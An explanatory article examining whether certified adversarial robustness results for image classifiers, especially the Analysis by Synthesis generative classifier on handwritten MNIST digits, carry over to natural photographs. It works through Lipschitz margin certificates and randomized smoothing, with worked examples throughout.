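# Whether certified robustness on simple image datasets transfers to natural images

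## What does a robustness certificate guarantee?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Modern classifiers label most ordinary test images correctly, but in 2013 two groups of researchers independently showed that someone with access to a classifier can usually alter a correctly classified image so slightly that it looks the same yet receives a wrong label. A small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer, is called an adversarial perturbation.

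A robustness certificate is a proof that, for a given image and classifier, no change smaller than a stated size can alter the label the classifier assigns. Some of the most striking results of this kind came from classifiers of handwritten digits. In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) built a similar classifier for small photographs but found it vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. They suggested that the usual way of measuring the distance between two images may work for digits but not for photographs.

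### Distances and threat models

A change is small only relative to some distance. To a computer an image is a list of numbers, and a perturbation δ is a list of the same length that someone adds to it. Two ways of measuring the size of δ dominate the field:

- **Euclidean (L2) distance:** ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²), the square root of the summed squared differences.
- **L-infinity distance:** ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|, the biggest difference at any single pixel value.

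Pixel values normally run from 0 to 255, and researchers divide them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. After this rescaling, an L2 distance of 1.0 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change ten pixels by 80 levels each or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each on the original scale (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

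An L-infinity limit lets every pixel value change at once, each by up to the limit. A 32 × 32 colour photograph has 3,072 pixel values, and if all of them shift by a limit of 8/255, the L2 size of the change is about 1.74. By contrast, an L2 limit of 0.5 lets one pixel value move through half its range, which the L-infinity limit forbids. A guarantee in one distance therefore implies only a weak guarantee in the other. For this photograph, an L2 radius of 0.5 implies an L-infinity radius of just 2.3 levels out of 255.

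The choice of distance and size is part of the threat model, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as the conditions under which a defence is claimed to be secure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says a threat model should specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In most work on image certificates, the attacker's goal is to cause any wrong label, and the attacker can make any change smaller than a radius r. The attacker's knowledge hardly matters, because a proof that no harmful change exists holds even against an attacker who has the classifier's full code and weights.

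The restriction on the attacker's capability matters most. Rotating the picture, altering the lighting or sticking a printed patch on the object may change the pixel values by much more than r, in which case the proof does not apply. The choice of distance also does not always rest on a theory of vision. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) use L2 to measure similarity because it is among the most common measures.

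### Why attacks overstate robustness and certificates understate it

For a given classifier, distance measure and radius r, the true robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and keeps labelling correctly under every change smaller than r. There are too many possible changes to test them all, so researchers find upper and lower bounds on this number instead.

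An attack searches for a change within the radius that flips the label, typically by following the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the pixels. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that image at that radius, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is, since a better search might succeed. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after the attacks that someone tried, so it can only equal or exceed the true robust accuracy.

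Careless counting can further inflate measured robustness. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, points out that many papers run several attacks and report only the error rate of the most successful one. Suppose ten attacks each fool a different tenth of the test images. Each attack alone has an error rate of 10%, yet every image is misclassified under one of them. Goodfellow recommends taking the worst attack for each image and then averaging over the images. Even then, the measured error is only a lower bound on the worst-case error.

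Tsuzuku and colleagues note that many defences in papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, proved inadequate soon after the acceptances were announced. The published robustness figures had measured only how well the defences withstood attacks known at the time.

The certified radius of an image is a distance around it within which the classifier's label provably does not change. Certified accuracy at r is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. According to the survey *SoK* (2020), verification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy against any attack, under the stated conditions. The bound is usually loose because most certification methods are conservative and sometimes fail to certify an image even though no harmful change exists. Exact methods avoid this, but they take too much computation to use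 on large networks. Cohen and colleagues knew of none that scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values that a network computes for one input).

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly. At radius 0.5, certificates cover 60 of those 90, and attacks fool the classifier on 20 of the other 30. Certified accuracy is then 60% and empirical robust accuracy is 70%. The true robust accuracy is somewhere between the two, because the remaining 10 images have been neither certified nor successfully attacked.

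The same sandwich holds for a single image. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the minimum adversarial distortion as the size of the smallest change that flips the label. Any successful attack gives an upper bound on it, and any certificate gives a lower one:

certified radius ≤ smallest adversarial change ≤ smallest change an attack has found

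A certificate establishes that a label is stable, not that it is correct. If a classifier confidently labels a cat as a frog, the certificate guarantees "frog" throughout the neighbourhood. This is why certified accuracy counts only correctly labelled images. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that neither robustness nor certifiability implies the other. A network may be hard to fool even if nobody can prove it, while a linear classifier is trivial to certify but its certified radii may be tiny.

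### The Lipschitz margin certificate

The simplest certificate needs two ingredients, a lead and a speed limit. Suppose a classifier computes one score per class, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and returns the class c with the highest score. For each rival class j the lead is f_c(x) − f_j(x). The label can change only if some lead shrinks to zero. Now suppose that no difference between two class scores changes by more than L per unit of distance. After a change δ, each lead is still at least

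f_c(x) − f_j(x) − L‖δ‖

and this stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than the lead divided by L. The smallest lead runs out first, so the certified radius is

R = min over j ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L

The number L is a Lipschitz constant: the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input.

A certified radius can be calculated by hand for a classifier that scores two-pixel images as 3x₁ for class A and 4x₂ for class B. The image x = (0.9, 0.15) scores 2.7 for A and 0.6 for B, so A leads by 2.1. The lead, 3x₁ − 4x₂, changes fastest in the direction (3, −4), at a rate of √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of L2 distance, so the certified L2 radius is 2.1 / 5 = 0.42. Moving the image that far in the direction that reduces the lead fastest gives (0.648, 0.486), where both scores equal 1.944. In L-infinity distance, both pixels may move by the full amount, so the rate is 3 +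 4 = 7 and the radius is 2.1 / 7 = 0.3. The tie is then at (0.6, 0.45).

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) proved that its version of the bound is exact for every linear classifier, meaning that the certified radius equals the size of the smallest perturbation that can change the prediction. By the paper's account, this was the first formal guarantee specific to each individual input.

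Weng and colleagues state the result with a separate constant for each rival class, so a class other than the runner-up can limit the radius. For example, a runner-up that trails by 1.5 with a constant of 3 allows a radius of 0.5, but a lower-scoring class that trails by 3 with a constant of 10 allows only 0.3.

L is hard to find for a neural network. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid upper bound, because a composition of functions stretches distances by at most the product of the functions' own maximum stretches, but this bound is often very loose. When Tsuzuku and colleagues tested a network with ordinary training, their calculated bound on L was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find by searching. This difference accounted for most of the gap between the certified radius and the smallest successful attack. A local constant, which covers only the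 neighbourhood of the image being certified, can give a tighter bound. Hein and Andriushchenko's local bounds were up to eight times smaller than global ones. They explain that an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply between classes, so the global constant is large even where the local one is small.

Overestimating L makes the certified radius smaller than it could be but leaves the proof valid, while underestimating L invalidates the proof. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, found that earlier papers had used a constant of 1 for the sigmoid, a standard building block of networks, when the exact value is 1/4. Certificates that relied on the larger value were pessimistic but still true. Weng and colleagues' robustness score, CLEVER, estimates the local constant from a sample of gradients and runs on ImageNet-sized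 networks. The sample can miss the steepest point, so CLEVER estimates a certified radius without guaranteeing it.

A more recent approach is to design the network so that L is known from the start, for example by building it entirely from layers with constant 1. Brau and colleagues explain that certifying an image then takes a single run of the network. For L2 distance, their formula divides the lead by √2·L. The √2 appears because their L limits how far the whole vector of scores can move, and moving that vector by one unit can close the gap between two of its entries by up to √2.

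Training still has to produce both large leads and a useful classifier, and these aims conflict. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that when the required radius becomes extremely large, the best solution is a constant function. Such a function gives every image the same label, so no perturbation can change its output, but it is useless as a classifier.

### Randomized smoothing

The second certificate uses majority vote to build a smoothed classifier, g, from any base classifier f, without calculating anything about the inside of a network. To classify an image x, g runs f on many copies of x, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value, and returns the label that f gives most often.

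Let pA be the probability that f returns the winning label on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Earlier researchers had proved guarantees for this construction, and Cohen and colleagues found the best possible one. The label of g cannot change within an L2 radius of

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. If the vote is closer, with pA = 0.6 and pB = 0.4, the radius drops to about 0.13.

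The proof looks for the worst base classifier consistent with the vote. Shifting the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all base classifiers that give the winning label to a share pA of the original cloud, which one gives it to the smallest share of the shifted cloud? With two classes, the answer is a classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For that classifier the winning share falls to

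Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

In the example, a shift of 1.163 equals 2.326 standard deviations of the noise, which lowers the share to Φ(0) = 0.5 and eliminates the majority. Any smaller shift leaves the majority in place, even in this worst case. Nobody can improve the formula without further information, because for every longer shift, some base classifier with the same vote shares has a smoothed label that changes. A particular network may well be robust to longer shifts, but we can't prove that from the vote shares alone.

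The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier f, so Cohen and colleagues could apply it to networks far too large for other certificates. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one of their smoothed classifiers had a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5, compared with 67% accuracy on unaltered images.

Smoothing has to estimate pA, because nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a value that pA almost certainly exceeds, then set pB to one minus that value. For each image, there was at most a 0.1% chance that the certified radius was wrong. The certificate therefore holds with high probability, whereas the Lipschitz margin is certain. Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on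 pA is only about 0.99993, which corresponds to a radius of 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ = 0.5. More noise raises the cap but makes the images harder to recognise. Certification is also slow, taking 110 seconds for one ImageNet photograph.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the base network may still be as fragile as ever. It also covers the exact majority vote, whereas a running system estimates that vote from a finite sample and abstains when the result is too close. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can push the vote towards a tie and force frequent abstentions.

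### Generative and discriminative classifiers

Both certificates apply to any classifier that meets their conditions, but the results on digits that started the debate came from an unusual design. Most image classifiers are discriminative: they learn p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the image x. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), how probable the image is under each label, and picks the label under which it is most probable. Bayes' rule connects the two:

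p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

The denominator in Bayes' rule, p(x), is the same for every label, so it doesn't affect which label is most probable. If all labels are equally common, p(y) doesn't affect it either, and the most probable label is the one with the highest likelihood, p(x|y). Suppose a model of threes assigns an image a log-likelihood of −1000 and a model of eights assigns it −1003. The image is then about 20 (e³) times as probable under the model of threes. If three and eight are the only candidates and are equally common, Bayes' rule gives "three" a probability of 95%.

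The generative task is harder because the model has to account for the whole image, including the parts that have no bearing on the label. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, argue that discriminative models often find shortcuts, which are features that separate the training classes without capturing what the objects look like. A model of the entire image should rely less on shortcuts, which is why the generative approach is appealing for robustness. Experiments were needed to find out where this reasoning holds.

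Log-likelihoods are scores, so the Lipschitz margin applies directly if the difference between two of them cannot change faster than some rate L. Many generative models cannot compute the likelihood and instead use the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable quantity that never exceeds the log-likelihood. The gap between the two can vary by label, so the ELBO may rank the labels differently from the true likelihood. A certificate then covers the classifier that uses the ELBO as its score. Chen and colleagues take this approach with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and derive both a Lipschitz certificate and a smoothing certificate for classifiers built from them.

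### The three datasets

Nearly all the evidence comes from three image datasets. The last column of the table shows how much each number in an image would change, on the scale from 0 to 255, if an L2 distance of 1.0 were spread evenly over all of them.

| Dataset | Image size | Numbers per image | Classes | Training images | L2 distance of 1.0, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 | 60,000 | 9.1 levels |
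| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 | 4.6 levels |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224, colour (a common input size) | 150,528 | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 0.7 levels |

MNIST contains the handwritten digits 0 to 9. LeCun, Cortes and Burges (*The MNIST Database*) took them from samples written by US Census Bureau employees and high-school students, scaled each digit to fit a 20 × 20 pixel box and centred it in the frame. The originals were black and white, and the scaling introduced the grey levels.

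CIFAR-10 holds tiny colour pictures of airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made it from a collection of 80 million pictures. They kept the classes mutually exclusive and left out pickup trucks. Its pictures are only slightly wider and taller than MNIST's, which makes it the natural first step from digits to photographs.

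ImageNet usually means the subset described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Its photographs come from Flickr and image search engines, and human workers checked the labels. The categories include "sea snake" and "sandwich" (*Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection*, 2016), and 120 of them are dog breeds. The object in a photograph may be small, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter.

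### Three things "transfer" could mean

Whether certified robustness transfers from digits to photographs depends on what is supposed to do the travelling.

A robustness certificate never transfers, because it applies only to one image and one classifier with a fixed set of weights. Another image needs its own calculation, even if it's from the same dataset, and so does the same image after the network is retrained. A certified accuracy of 60% on a test set summarizes separate proofs for individual images. It supports a statistical expectation about similar images but doesn't prove that any of them is robust.

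A method for building and certifying classifiers may not keep working on new data. It can fail by certifying almost no images at a useful radius, either because the classifier labels too few correctly under noise or because its top score leads the runner-up by too little for its Lipschitz constant. The mathematics behind the method rarely fails. The smoothing theorem, for example, holds for photographs as well as for handwritten digits.

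The same certified radius can guarantee something different in practice on simple and natural images. An L2 distance of 1.0 can shift every pixel of an MNIST digit by nine levels. Spread over an ImageNet photograph, the same distance shifts each color value by less than one level, although an attacker may also concentrate it in a small patch. Zimmermann and colleagues note that Euclidean distance matches human perception poorly on natural images, so a radius may exclude changes that nobody would notice and include some that stand out.

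The disagreement over digits and photographs is about methods and about the meaning of radii.

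## How was a generative classifier proved robust on handwritten digits?

By 2018 researchers had broken most proposed defences against adversarial perturbations, and the best remaining defence on MNIST resisted L-infinity perturbations but not L2 ones. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) argued in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* that even this toy dataset was unsolved. They would consider it solved once a model reached 99% accuracy on ordinary test images and its adversarial examples looked to a person as if they could belong to either class. They proposed a generative classifier, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), and derived a certified radius for it.

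ABS recognises handwritten digits using ten models, each of which can produce images of only one digit. Given a new image, it searches for the closest match that each model can produce. It then returns the digit whose model came closest, after penalising unusual matches.

Earlier defences replaced the incoming image with the nearest one that a single generative model of all the digits could produce, then passed the result to an ordinary classifier. Schott and colleagues argue that many adversarial examples already look like normal data, so the replacement changes little, and that the classifier at the end is as easy to fool as before. ABS chooses the label by comparing the image with the ten redrawings, so it needs no separate classifier.

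### One autoencoder per digit

Each of the ten models is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks. The decoder turns a short list of numbers, the code z, into an image, and the encoder produces candidate codes for a given image. In ABS a code has eight numbers, while an MNIST image has 784. Schott and colleagues trained each VAE only on its own digit, using roughly 6,000 images.

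A VAE assigns a likelihood to an image by way of an imagined process. Draw a code from a standard normal distribution p(z), so that codes near zero are common and codes far from zero are rare. Run the decoder G to get the image G(z), then add independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every pixel. The likelihood of x is the probability density with which this process produces x, averaged over all codes:

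p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

Because the ABS decoder for a digit y has only learned that digit, its p(x) serves as the p(x|y) that a generative classifier needs.

The integral covers every possible code, and each code needs its own run of the decoder, so nobody can compute it exactly. Almost all of its value comes from the few codes whose images resemble x. The encoder therefore proposes a distribution q(z|x) concentrated on such codes. Rewriting the integral as an average over q gives

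log p(x) = log E_q[ p(x|z) p(z) / q(z|x) ] ≥ E_q[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. For 1 and 100, for instance, the base-10 logarithm of the average is about 1.7, while the average of the logarithms is 1.

The ELBO is higher when the model rebuilds the image accurately from the proposed codes. It also subtracts a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and here penalises codes that are rare under p(z). Training adjusts both networks to raise the ELBO on images of the chosen digit.

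### Classifying by search

Schott and colleagues use the encoders only during training. At test time, they search for a code for each digit by trying 8,000 random codes, keeping the best one, and improving it with 50 steps of gradient descent. An encoder could produce a code in one quick run, but it is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker might find a small change to the image that makes it produce a bad code for the right digit.

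Classifying one image this way takes 80,000 trial codes and 500 gradient steps across the ten digits. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the design looks hard to scale to datasets with many classes, because each class needs its own autoencoder and search.

Condessa and Kolter (2020) took another approach to the same weakness in *Provably robust deep generative models*. They derived a lower bound on the ELBO that holds under attack, and trained a VAE to maximize it. The bound limits how far an attacker can lower an image's likelihood under one model. A classifier needs more than this bound because its label depends on how several likelihoods compare.

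The search in ABS uses a single best code where the ELBO has an average over many. With that replacement the KL term becomes ‖z‖²/2 plus a constant, and log p(x|z) becomes −‖G(z) − x‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. The constants are the same for all ten digits. Dropping them and multiplying by −2σ² turns the score into a cost:

E_c(x) = min over z of ( ‖G_c(z) − x‖² + σ²‖z‖² )

ABS returns the digit with the lowest loss. The main part of the loss is the squared L2 distance between the image and its reconstruction, and the rest is a penalty for using an unusual code. A score based on a single code may exceed the true log-likelihood, so it is not a proper ELBO. The certificate still holds because it covers the classifier that ranks digits by this loss.

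ABS also computes a confidence for each digit by exponentiating the scaled scores, adding the same small constant to each, and dividing by the total. If an image resembles no digit, the ten exponentials are tiny compared with the constant, and every digit gets a confidence of about 10%. The ranking of the digits stays the same, so this step doesn't affect the certificate either.

Schott and colleagues altered random noise to make each classifier at least 90% confident that it was seeing a chosen digit. An ordinary network reached that confidence on unrecognisable patterns, but ABS did not.

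### Deriving the certified radius

Take an image x that ABS labels correctly, and let an attacker add a change δ of L2 size ε. Three quantities determine how large ε can safely be:

- **a** is the distance from x to the reconstruction that the search chose for the correct digit.
- **z** is the code of that reconstruction.
- **d** is the distance from x to the nearest image that the decoder of some other digit can produce.

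The cost of the correct digit can rise only so far. Its old code z is still available after the change, and the reconstruction G(z) has not moved. The image has moved by ε, so by the triangle inequality it is now at most a + ε away from that reconstruction. A new search might find a better code, but that would only lower the cost. Hence

cost of the correct digit ≤ (a + ε)² + σ²‖z‖²

The cost of a rival digit can fall only so far. Every image that the rival's decoder can produce was at least d away, so it is still at least d − ε away. The surcharge for the rival's code cannot be negative. As long as ε is smaller than d,

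cost of the rival ≥ (d − ε)²

The label cannot change while the first bound is below the second. Expanding both squares produces an ε² on each side, which cancels and leaves 2ε(a + d) < d² − a² − σ²‖z‖². The certified radius is therefore

R = min over rival digits of (d² − a² − σ²‖z‖²) / (2(d + a))

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose the best redrawing of a "3" as a 3 is at distance a = 2, and the nearest image from any other decoder is at d = 4. Let σ² be 0.5 and ‖z‖² be 8, the average for a code of eight numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The radius is then (16 − 4 − 4) / (2 × 6) = 0.67. Before the attack, the correct digit has a penalty of 8 and every rival has a penalty of at least 16. After a change of size 0.67, the correct digit's penalty is at most 2.67² + 4 = 11.1 and each rival's is at least 3.33² = 11.1. These bounds are equal, so the proof does not cover larger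 changes.

Schott and colleagues print a different final formula, which does not follow from their own two bounds. They leave d unsquared, which adds a distance to a log-likelihood, and they give a KL term the wrong sign. Their bounds lead to the formula above once a stray constant is removed. The misprint may not have affected their calculations, but they don't list a, d and z for individual images, so a reader can't check from the paper which version produced the published averages.

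### Why the decoder's Lipschitz constant drops out

If the surcharge for the code is zero, the formula simplifies to

R = (d − a) / 2

This is a Lipschitz margin certificate of the kind described earlier, with d − a as the lead. Moving an image by one unit changes its distance to any fixed set of images by at most one unit, so d − a, the difference between two such distances, changes by at most two. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore 2.

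The result does not depend on the decoder's Lipschitz constant, even though the decoder is a neural network. ABS uses the pixels only when it subtracts them from a finished reconstruction, whereas a discriminative network passes them through every layer, and each layer may amplify a change. The triangle inequality still holds even if small changes in the code cause large, erratic changes in the decoder's output. ABS thus avoids the loose estimates of Lipschitz constants that made other certificates so small.

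The same certificate applies to the nearest-prototype classifier, a much older design that stores example images, or prototypes, for each class and returns the label of the closest one. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) use only the triangle inequality to prove that the label cannot change if the image moves by less than (d − a)/2, where a is the distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class and d is the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. ABS works much like a prototype classifier with infinitely many prototypes for each digit, one for every code.

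This protection depends on comparing images pixel by pixel. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, consider classifiers that run the image through a network and then compare the output with prototypes. An unconstrained network can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a huge change in its output, so a radius around the output guarantees nothing about the image. They show that if the network has a known Lipschitz constant L near the image, dividing the output radius by L gives a guaranteed radius in pixels. This guarantee therefore requires a Lipschitz constant, which ABS had avoided.

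Comparing pixels also has a drawback, because a large certified radius requires the correct digit's decoder to come much closer to the image, in L2 distance, than any other decoder can.

### What the classifier achieved on MNIST

ABS labelled 99.0% of unaltered test digits correctly, almost the same as an ordinary convolutional network. Its mean certified L2 radius over the test set was 0.690. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, shifts each pixel by about 6 of 255 grey levels.

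Schott and colleagues quote a mean of 0.48 for Hein and Andriushchenko's adversarially trained network, which also had 99% accuracy and used a single hidden layer of 1,024 units. The mean for ABS was more than 40% higher, and was obtained without bounding the steepness of any network.

Attacks on ABS suggest that it withstands larger changes than the proof guarantees. Schott and colleagues ran eight kinds of L2 attack on it and recorded the smallest successful change for each image. The table compares the results with those for the ordinary network and for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a test image the label of the most similar training image.

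| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Median smallest L2 attack | Accuracy under attack at L2 1.5 | Median smallest L-infinity attack | Accuracy under attack at L-infinity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 1.1 | 8% | 0.08 | 0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 | 53% | 0.19 | 22% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 | 80% | 0.23 | 8% |

Fooling ABS took changes about twice as large in L2 distance as fooling the ordinary network. Many of the altered digits were close to the point where a person would start to see the other digit, which was the paper's second condition for solving MNIST. The median number of pixels that had to change before the label flipped was 22 for ABS and 9 for the ordinary network.

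The L-infinity results are much weaker. At a limit of 0.3, attacks left ABS with 8% accuracy, although a variant that first rounds every pixel to black or white kept 77%. The low figure is unsurprising because ABS scores images by L2 distance, and moving all 784 pixels by 0.3 produces a change with an L2 size of 8.4, more than three times that of the median L2 attack that fools ABS. How ABS compares with other classifiers also depends on the limit. At 0.3 the nearest-neighbour classifier is more accurate than ABS, even though the median L-infinity attack on it is smaller.

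Schott and colleagues also give a median certified radius of 0.06 in L-infinity distance, but this is too high unless their code differed from the derivation printed in their appendix. If a reconstruction differs from the image by r at some pixel, an attacker who can change that pixel by ε can raise the correct digit's squared distance by 2ε|r| + ε². The printed derivation instead has a term that lowers the distance.

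### The gap between the bound and the attacks

The mean certified radius of 0.690 is less than a third of the median attack distance of 2.3. A mean and a median are not strictly comparable, but that does not explain such a wide gap.

Schott and colleagues do not report certified accuracy at 1.5, the L2 limit they used for attacks, but it can be at most 46%. Their mean certified radius is 0.690, and since no radius is negative, the mean would be higher if more than 46% of the digits had a radius of at least 1.5. Attacks at that limit failed on 80% of the digits. So for at least a third of the test set, no attack within 1.5 succeeded, but the certificate doesn't reach 1.5.

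Much of the gap probably arises because the proof is conservative. The derivation assumes that one change can move the image directly away from its own reconstruction and directly towards the rival digit's. Both can happen at once only if the image lies on the straight line between the two reconstructions. Schott and colleagues remark that requiring the same δ in both bounds might give a tighter result. The derivation also uses the nearest image that can be generated for the rival digit, with no penalty even if that image needs a very unusual code, while the correct digit keeps the code it had before the change.

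Prototype classifiers show how much the direction of the change can matter. For two fixed prototypes p and q, the boundary between the classes is a flat surface halfway between them, and the exact distance from the image to that surface is

(d² − a²) / (2‖p − q‖)

The triangle-inequality bound replaces ‖p − q‖ with d + a, which gives a radius of 1.0 when a = 2 and d = 4. If the image differs from its own prototype only in details unrelated to the difference between p and q, such as a smudge in the corner, the line from p to x is at right angles to the line from p to q. ‖p − q‖ is then √12, or about 3.46, and the exact radius is 1.73.

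Voráček and Hein measured this effect on a prototype classifier for MNIST. The mean certified L2 radius was 0.39 using the triangle inequality, 1.86 using the distance to the flat surface, and 1.99 using an exact calculation. For an older prototype classifier, replacing the simple bound with an exact calculation raised the share of digits proved robust at a radius of 1.58 from 34.4% to 67.1%, without making the classifier itself any more robust.

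The true radii of ABS are therefore plausibly well above 0.690. But the exact formula does not carry over directly, because ABS has a continuous family of rival images, and the rival whose decision boundary is closest to the input need not be the nearest rival. Applying the formula would require searching over codes for the smallest radius, which is harder than finding the smallest distance.

The attack results could also overstate ABS's robustness. ABS computes its score through a search, so an attacker cannot get the gradient directly and has to estimate it by changing pixels slightly and observing the scores. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this may give ABS an unfair advantage. They included attacks that need only the final label, and they designed one specifically for ABS. It finds the best reconstruction under the most likely wrong digit, moves the image 1% of the way towards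 it, and repeats until the label flips, then backtracks to make the change as small as possible. Its median change was 2.7, slightly worse than the 2.4 reached by a general-purpose attack with estimated gradients.

A later calculation suggests that the attacks were close to as effective as possible against the nearest-neighbour classifier, a simpler relative of ABS. They left it with 53% accuracy at an L2 distance of 1.5, and Voráček and Hein computed the exact figure for such a classifier as 52.1%. Neither paper reports a comparable check for ABS itself.

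Proofs for other classifiers have since reached similar levels. Voráček and Hein's prototype classifier has an exact robust accuracy of 75.5% at L2 1.5 and 97.3% accuracy on unaltered digits. They also quote a smoothed network with 81.8% certified accuracy at the same radius, though this guarantee holds only with high probability. ABS's accuracy of 80% was slightly lower, and it was measured against attacks rather than proved.

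### An estimate that depends on the search

In the derivation, d is the distance to the nearest image that a rival class's decoder can produce from any code. Schott and colleagues estimate d with 8,000 random trials and a short gradient descent. They state that their bound assumes this search finds the global minimum, but they consider the assumption safe in practice because the space of codes is smooth and has only eight dimensions.

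If the search for the correct digit finds a poor code, the bound still holds, because any code gives a valid upper limit on that digit's cost. The radius just comes out smaller. But an error in the search for a rival digit can make the radius too large. In the earlier example, suppose some code for another digit produces an image at distance 3, but the search misses it and returns d = 4. The calculated radius is 0.67, while the correct distance gives (9 − 4 − 4) / (2 × 5) = 0.1. An attack between those two sizes might succeed even though the calculated radius rules it out.

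Schott and colleagues repeated the calculation ten times with different random seeds, and the mean bound varied by only about 0.005. The search is therefore consistent, but ten runs could all miss the same narrow region of codes. Eight thousand points also cover an eight-dimensional space sparsely, since a regular grid with only three points along each axis already has 6,561.

A strict proof would need a guarantee about the codes between the trial points. One could bound how fast the decoder's output changes with its code and then test a sufficiently fine grid. However, a grid with 100 points per axis would have 10¹⁶ codes for each digit. The proof would also need the decoder's Lipschitz constant, which the triangle inequality had made unnecessary.

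The assumption affects the classifier's predictions as well as the bound. The certificate applies to an ideal version of ABS that always finds the best code. The real version runs a new search for each image, and after a small change to the image it may not find a code for the correct digit as good as the old one. The label could then change inside the certified radius even if d was calculated correctly. Randomized smoothing has a similar gap, but its chance of giving a wrong radius has a known limit. Nobody has calculated such a limit for the search in ABS.

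Khan and colleagues apply a stricter standard to their own work, calling its robustness empirical rather than certified because they encourage a Lipschitz constraint by testing random points around the training images. By that standard, the 0.690 for ABS is an estimate of a certified radius. The theorem behind it holds for exact minima, but the search used to find those minima might have missed them.

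## What makes handwritten digits an easy case?

Whatever the classifier, some of the robustness measured on MNIST comes from two properties of the images that photographs lack. First, almost every pixel of an MNIST digit is close to black or white, so an attacker has to change it a great deal before it could pass for the opposite colour. A classifier can exploit this with one line of code that rounds each pixel to black or white. Second, digits of the same class tend to be close together in Euclidean distance, which helps ABS and other classifiers that compare images pixel by pixel.

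### Rounding every pixel

Suppose every pixel of an image is exactly 0 (black) or 1 (white). Before running its network, a classifier rounds each pixel, turning values below 0.5 into 0 and all others into 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by less than 0.5 cannot change how any pixel rounds, so the network receives the same image and gives the same label. This proves an L-infinity radius of 0.5 for any network, however fragile it is without the rounding.

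*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any image into a uniform grey, so no classifier can be robust to changes that large.

Rounding gives much less protection in L2 distance. Flipping one rounded pixel takes a change of at least 0.5, so flipping k of them takes an L2 distance of at least

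√(k × 0.5²) = 0.5√k

Flipping one rounded pixel takes an L2 perturbation of 0.5, flipping four takes 1.0, and flipping nine takes 1.5. Every network that rounds its inputs therefore has a certified L2 radius of 0.5. A larger radius requires a network that keeps its label when several pixels flip, and rounding does not help with that.

### The grey edges of real digits

Real MNIST digits fall short of this ideal because they have grey pixels along the edges of their strokes. A pixel with a value of 0.4 crosses the threshold after a change of 0.1. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.3, an attacker can flip any pixel between 0.2 and 0.8. Grey pixels also take less L2 distance to flip than black ones. Flipping 25 pixels with a value of 0.4 takes √25 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as flipping a single black pixel.

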